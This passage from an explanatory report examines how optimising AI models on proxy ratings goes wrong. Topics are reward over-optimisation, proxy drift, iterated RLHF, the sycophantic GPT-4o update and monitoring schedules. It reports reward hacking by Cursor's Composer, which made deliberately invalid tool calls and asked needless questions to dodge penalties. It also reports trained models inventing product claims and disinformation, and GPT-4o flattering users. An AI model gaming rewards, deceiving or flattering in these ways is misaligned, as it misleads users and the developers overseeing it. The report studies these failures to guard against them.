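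One response is to put the maintainers' judgment into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the coding company Cognition with 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task and listed what a change would need before they would merge it. A change that fails any essential requirement, called a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria.

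The grading includes checks that ordinary tests lack. For example, the model's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which would catch tests that check nothing relevant to the fix. A language model also adapts the hidden tests to harmless differences, such as a function's name, and reviews the quality of the code. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution.

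One coding task required a single function to print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if the maintainers later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer who wrote the task had classed this fault as a blocker. A test of the current output would miss it, so an expert's judgment about future changes is more useful here than the available outcome.

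Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On those 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The benchmark doesn't measure how the code holds up over the following years, so the maintainers' criteria remain forecasts, though well-informed ones.

### Sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who each read two messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one most of the audience chose. In a variant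 called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o then checked about a thousand new messages from each model for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain, in percentage points, is the trained model's share of choices against the original, minus 50%.

| Content flagged | Qwen: gain | Qwen: share flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: share flagged |
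|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims (sales) | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour (social media) | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

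Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually from a low level and by a small amount. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, but Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

The sales figures in El and Zou's abstract, a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised deception by 5.7%, and text feedback raised deception by 14.0% with a gain of 5.9 points. Even the 14.0% figure is weak evidence, because El and Zou ran the deception check three times and in two of those runs it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training.

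A second version of the experiment used an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more often, and on average false product claims increased by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, and its effect depends on what the audience rewards.

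The gains did carry over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. People compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and nobody bought anything. Both the simulated sales and the human choices were therefore closer to immediate ratings than to outcomes. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and punish invented claims.

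### A bad measurement or the wrong goal

An outcome can mislead training because developers measure it badly or because it is the wrong goal. They can tell which by asking whether they would be happy with a model that scored perfectly on a perfect measure of that outcome. If they would, only the measurement needs fixing.

In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. That pitch counts as a success when measured by a simulated choice. If the company waited to see whether customers kept the case, a false claim would be more likely to count against the pitch. Tests that accept an incomplete fix are also bad measurements, and more thorough tests would help.

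Better measurement doesn't help when the goal is wrong. In a post about a bombing, another trained model raised the number of deaths from the 78 reported to 80. A platform could measure readers' attention perfectly and still reward that post. More accurate measurement would only help a model learn which made-up details attract readers. The loan experiment had the same fault, since the researchers recorded the "correct" decisions without error but didn't want a model to reproduce them. Code that works but is hard to maintain is a milder case, because working code is only part of the goal.

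Raters can catch either fault. A reviewer can notice that a fix is incomplete, and a fact-checker can compare a post with its source and withhold the reward no matter how many people read the post. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, but warn that no single check covers every kind of harm. Raters also need to be able to see the fault. In the loan experiment, the monitor read every summary and missed the bias, which the researchers found only by changing the applicants' nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

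The support company could have both problems. Its 30-day record counts a case as solved when the customer simply gave up, an error the company could correct by phoning some of these customers. But even a perfectly accurate record would favour an assistant that settled every billing dispute with a full refund. A manager who read a few dozen transcripts would notice those refunds long before the 30 days were over.

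## What happens when a model is optimised against the fast signal?

An accurate map from ratings to outcomes can stop holding within a few months. This weakening of the link between a proxy and the outcome over time is called proxy drift. Training a policy on the ratings adds to the drift that would happen anyway, and harder training adds more.

### Three causes of proxy drift

Suppose 75% of the support conversations rated solved used to stay solved, and now only 65% do. The policy may now give replies unlike any the raters had seen when the company fitted the map, such as confident explanations of faults it has misdiagnosed. The raters may have changed, for example because new staff are more lenient. Or the world may have changed, perhaps because a new software release has a bug that comes back whatever the assistant advises.

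To tell these causes apart, the company can keep using a frozen version of the assistant for a small random share of conversations. It can also ask its current raters to re-rate a fixed set of old transcripts.

| Cause | Rated solved and stayed solved, frozen version | Same, current version | Old transcripts, rated again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy moved | 75% | 65% | Same verdicts |
| The raters became lenient | 65% | 65% | More rated solved |
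| The world changed | 65% | 65% | Same verdicts |

If customers supply the ratings, the company can't ask last year's customers to rate again, so the last two causes are hard to separate, but recalibrating deals with either. If the policy has changed, recalibrating helps only for a while, because further training pushes the policy towards whatever the new calibration still overrates.

### The over-optimisation curve

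Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured what happens as optimisation moves a policy away from its starting point. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

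They measured movement by the KL divergence, K, which is zero if the policy's answers are as likely as before and grows as they become more different. With d = √K, the gold score followed one of two formulas. The first is for best-of-n, where the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In words, each unit of movement earns about α at first under best-of-n, but the return shrinks as the policy moves further, at a rate set by β. Eventually more movement lowers the gold score, even though the small model's score keeps rising. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

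| Answers to choose from | K | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but in these experiments the penalty only acted like stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

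Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, each extra point from the small model would mean an average gain of half a point in the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the small model's errors must grow as the policy's answers become less like those it was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from short answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

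The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model's scores and its raters' labels. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that it doesn't cover the gap between those labels and what people actually want.

Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. The true reward may not improve even at the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

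### How far a policy can move on a given amount of data

More ratings should allow a policy to move further before it goes wrong. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developers have M comparisons. The average gain in quality can't exceed

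σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A policy that stays close to the original can't favour good answers very strongly, which gives the K. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the policy can at most choose the best of the relevant ones. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which gives the logarithm.

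The allowed movement K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many comparisons allow K to increase by about 2.3. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. The best gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. A plain logarithm fit almost as well in the main test (0.990 against 0.992), so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than the exact formula. They selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tried the rule with human raters or in training a policy. The theory also assumes the comparisons are evidence of true quality, so it doesn't cover errors that all the raters share.

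### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Developers often respond to drift with iterated RLHF. They collect new ratings of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total movement, d, into k rounds should raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if each round is as productive as the first. Using two rounds instead of one would add 0.69βd, while going from three rounds to four would add only 0.29βd.

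Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once K passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at such distances. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

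Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. However, restarting discards anything useful the policy has learned.

Fresh labels don't always correct the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy writes the answers on which the next reward model trains, so it influences its own future rewards. A policy that took this into account would maximise

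effective reward = current reward + steering term

The steering term measures how training the reward model on an answer would change the policy's later rewards. Standard methods leave it out, so the policy shifts toward answers that the current reward model overrates, and those answers dominate the next round of data. If the reward model can't learn to score them correctly without getting others wrong, its errors can get worse. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model often helped a great deal.

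Their remedy is to put a version of the missing term back. The full term isn't automatically safe, since it also gives a bonus to answers that would teach the reward model to overrate the policy. The simplified version considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own reward:

correction = −(reward − true value) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how easily training changes the reward for that answer. The correction lowers the score of overrated answers and raises the score of underrated ones. Developers don't know an answer's true value, so a practical version compares the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its score further.

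Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a policy with one billion parameters and had another language model compare its answers with those from standard training. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences won 63% of the comparisons, and the practical version won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The practical version's advantage is small and comes from a single test, and language models both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

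### Hearts from users of Meta's chatbot

Feedback from users avoids one weakness of hired raters, since users know what they wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests.

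None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 0, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight.

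Optimising too strongly for hearts also produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they end a conversation on a warm note, so the reward model may have correctly predicted that such endings attract hearts. But a heart for a goodbye is little evidence that the answer was useful. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts couldn't reveal this problem because it didn't measure usefulness.

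### How a new signal weakened an old one in GPT-4o

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 failed partly because of how it combined reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

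OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the flattery when combined. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It did not report how the reward signals were weighted or any experiment isolating the thumbs data, so the explanation is plausible but undemonstrated.

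A small increase in the weight on the thumbs signal can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward and 3 points lower on the thumbs signal. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs, the honest reply's combined reward is 0.1 higher than the flattering reply's, but with a weight of 0.4 it is 0.2 lower.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured flattery. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

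The live test was weak evidence because the company's usual measures for such tests include thumbs ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval without being more useful, a test based on those ratings would still show an improvement.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when live tests look good.

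### A new checkpoint every five hours

The coding tool Cursor shortened the loop between users and training much further. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. Turn users' responses into rewards and update the model.
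3. Run the new version, called a checkpoint, through a set of tests.
4. Deploy it if it hasn't become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. This gives the reward less time to go out of date as the policy changes.

In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The reward may also already include something close to the first two measures, which would make them weak evidence of lasting quality.

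Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally dropped cases with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a dropped case receives no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

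The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and nothing penalised it for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. While monitoring Composer, the team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

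Cursor's earlier model, which suggests code as people type, can similarly avoid a penalty by staying silent, but this is by design. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. Silence is a good choice when nobody has asked for anything, but it is a worse one for Composer, whose users had given it a task.

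Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but users who need working code will object, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. Their explicit condition, "If our reward truly captures what users want", seems to have failed for GPT-4o, since users gave good ratings to a model that flattered them.

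Users can also report only what they notice in time. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a user can find that a program crashes, but not that its design will make next year's changes difficult. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

### 144 checkpoints before the first result

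Suppose the support company copied this schedule but kept its 30-day outcome. It would ship 30 × 24 / 5 = 144 checkpoints before it had complete results for the first one. A fault in the first checkpoint that took weeks to show could affect a whole month of customer conversations, or 100,000 in total.

With 2,000 follow-ups a month, each checkpoint would also have only about 14 outcomes, so the margin of error on its success rate would be about 25 percentage points.

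The company should compare new versions with a frozen one from before the training began, because comparing each checkpoint with the one before would miss a slow decline. Suppose every update lowers the true success rate by 0.05 points while the ratings rise. The company would need about 14 million outcomes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such step. After 144 steps the total loss is 7.2 points, and about 700 outcomes for each version would be enough to detect it.

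Limits on movement have the same weakness if they apply only to single updates. Suppose each checkpoint moves a distance of d = 0.1 from the last, so K is 0.01. If all the steps go in the same direction and distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assume, the total after 144 steps is d = 14.4, or K = 207. In practice some steps would partly cancel each other, but a limit that looks strict for each update can still allow a large change over a month.

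### Checks for a policy that keeps changing

Each week, the company can choose one checkpoint as a reference version, serve it to a random share of customers all week, and follow up a random sample of them. Spreading 2,000 follow-ups over a month gives about 470 for each weekly version, enough for a margin of error of 4.3 points. The sample must not depend on the ratings, or the company could miss failures that raters score highly. Wolf and colleagues' results support collecting fresh labels for each new policy, but they used immediate labels from the same model that judged the final result, and did not test outcomes that take a month.

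Between checks, the company can limit how far the policy moves from the last version with known outcomes. Gao and colleagues' curve and Aouad and colleagues' bound both support a limit in simulations, but neither gives a specific limit a company could apply to its own product. Stopping at the limit matters more in continuous training, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one. In a similar setup, Wolf and colleagues' policies often failed to recover.

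Some outcomes should stay out of training. If the company sets aside 500 of its 2,000 monthly outcomes at random, it can check the success rate to within about 4.2 percentage points. The check stays independent only if the company doesn't use those outcomes to fit the reward model, adjust the calibration or pick the best of many checkpoints, because each use would gradually make the check another optimisation target. This reasoning is statistical, and none of the experiments above tested the safeguard directly. The GPT-4o launch illustrates the risk of relying on a test that resembles the training signal.

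A possible schedule combines these checks with faster ones:

| When | What the company checks | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Tests for known faults; how often the assistant asks questions, escalates or produces a case that drops out of the data | Don't deploy |
| Every two days | Repeat contacts within 48 hours, compared with the frozen version | Pause training and read transcripts |
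| Every week | Total movement since the last version with known outcomes | Stop training until more outcomes arrive |
| 30 days after each weekly sample | Held-out outcomes, compared with the predictions and the frozen version | Recalibrate or roll back |

The checks at every checkpoint resemble Cursor's practice. They could have caught both of Composer's exploits early, because each exploit changed a simple count, but they can't catch a fault that nobody has thought to count.

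When the 30-day outcomes arrive, the company must decide whether to recalibrate or roll back the model. If predictions for the frozen and current versions are wrong by the same amount, the raters or the world have probably changed, and recalibrating is enough. If the current version has a clearly lower success rate than the frozen one, the company should roll back, however good the ratings are. If predictions are too high only for the current version, but it still does better than the frozen one, the company can keep it, recalibrate, and let the model change less before the next check.

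The company should set the thresholds before it sees the results. OpenAI had no such rule for flattery in April 2025, so it had to weigh testers' doubts against good test results just before a launch. A strict rule also helps prevent needless rollbacks. If the company tests for harm every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks. Lowering the weekly risk to 0.4% keeps the total near 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect.

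Restoring an old version may also leave the problem in the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for a later model, GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A support company that rolls back its assistant should therefore also keep the faulty version's replies out of later training data.
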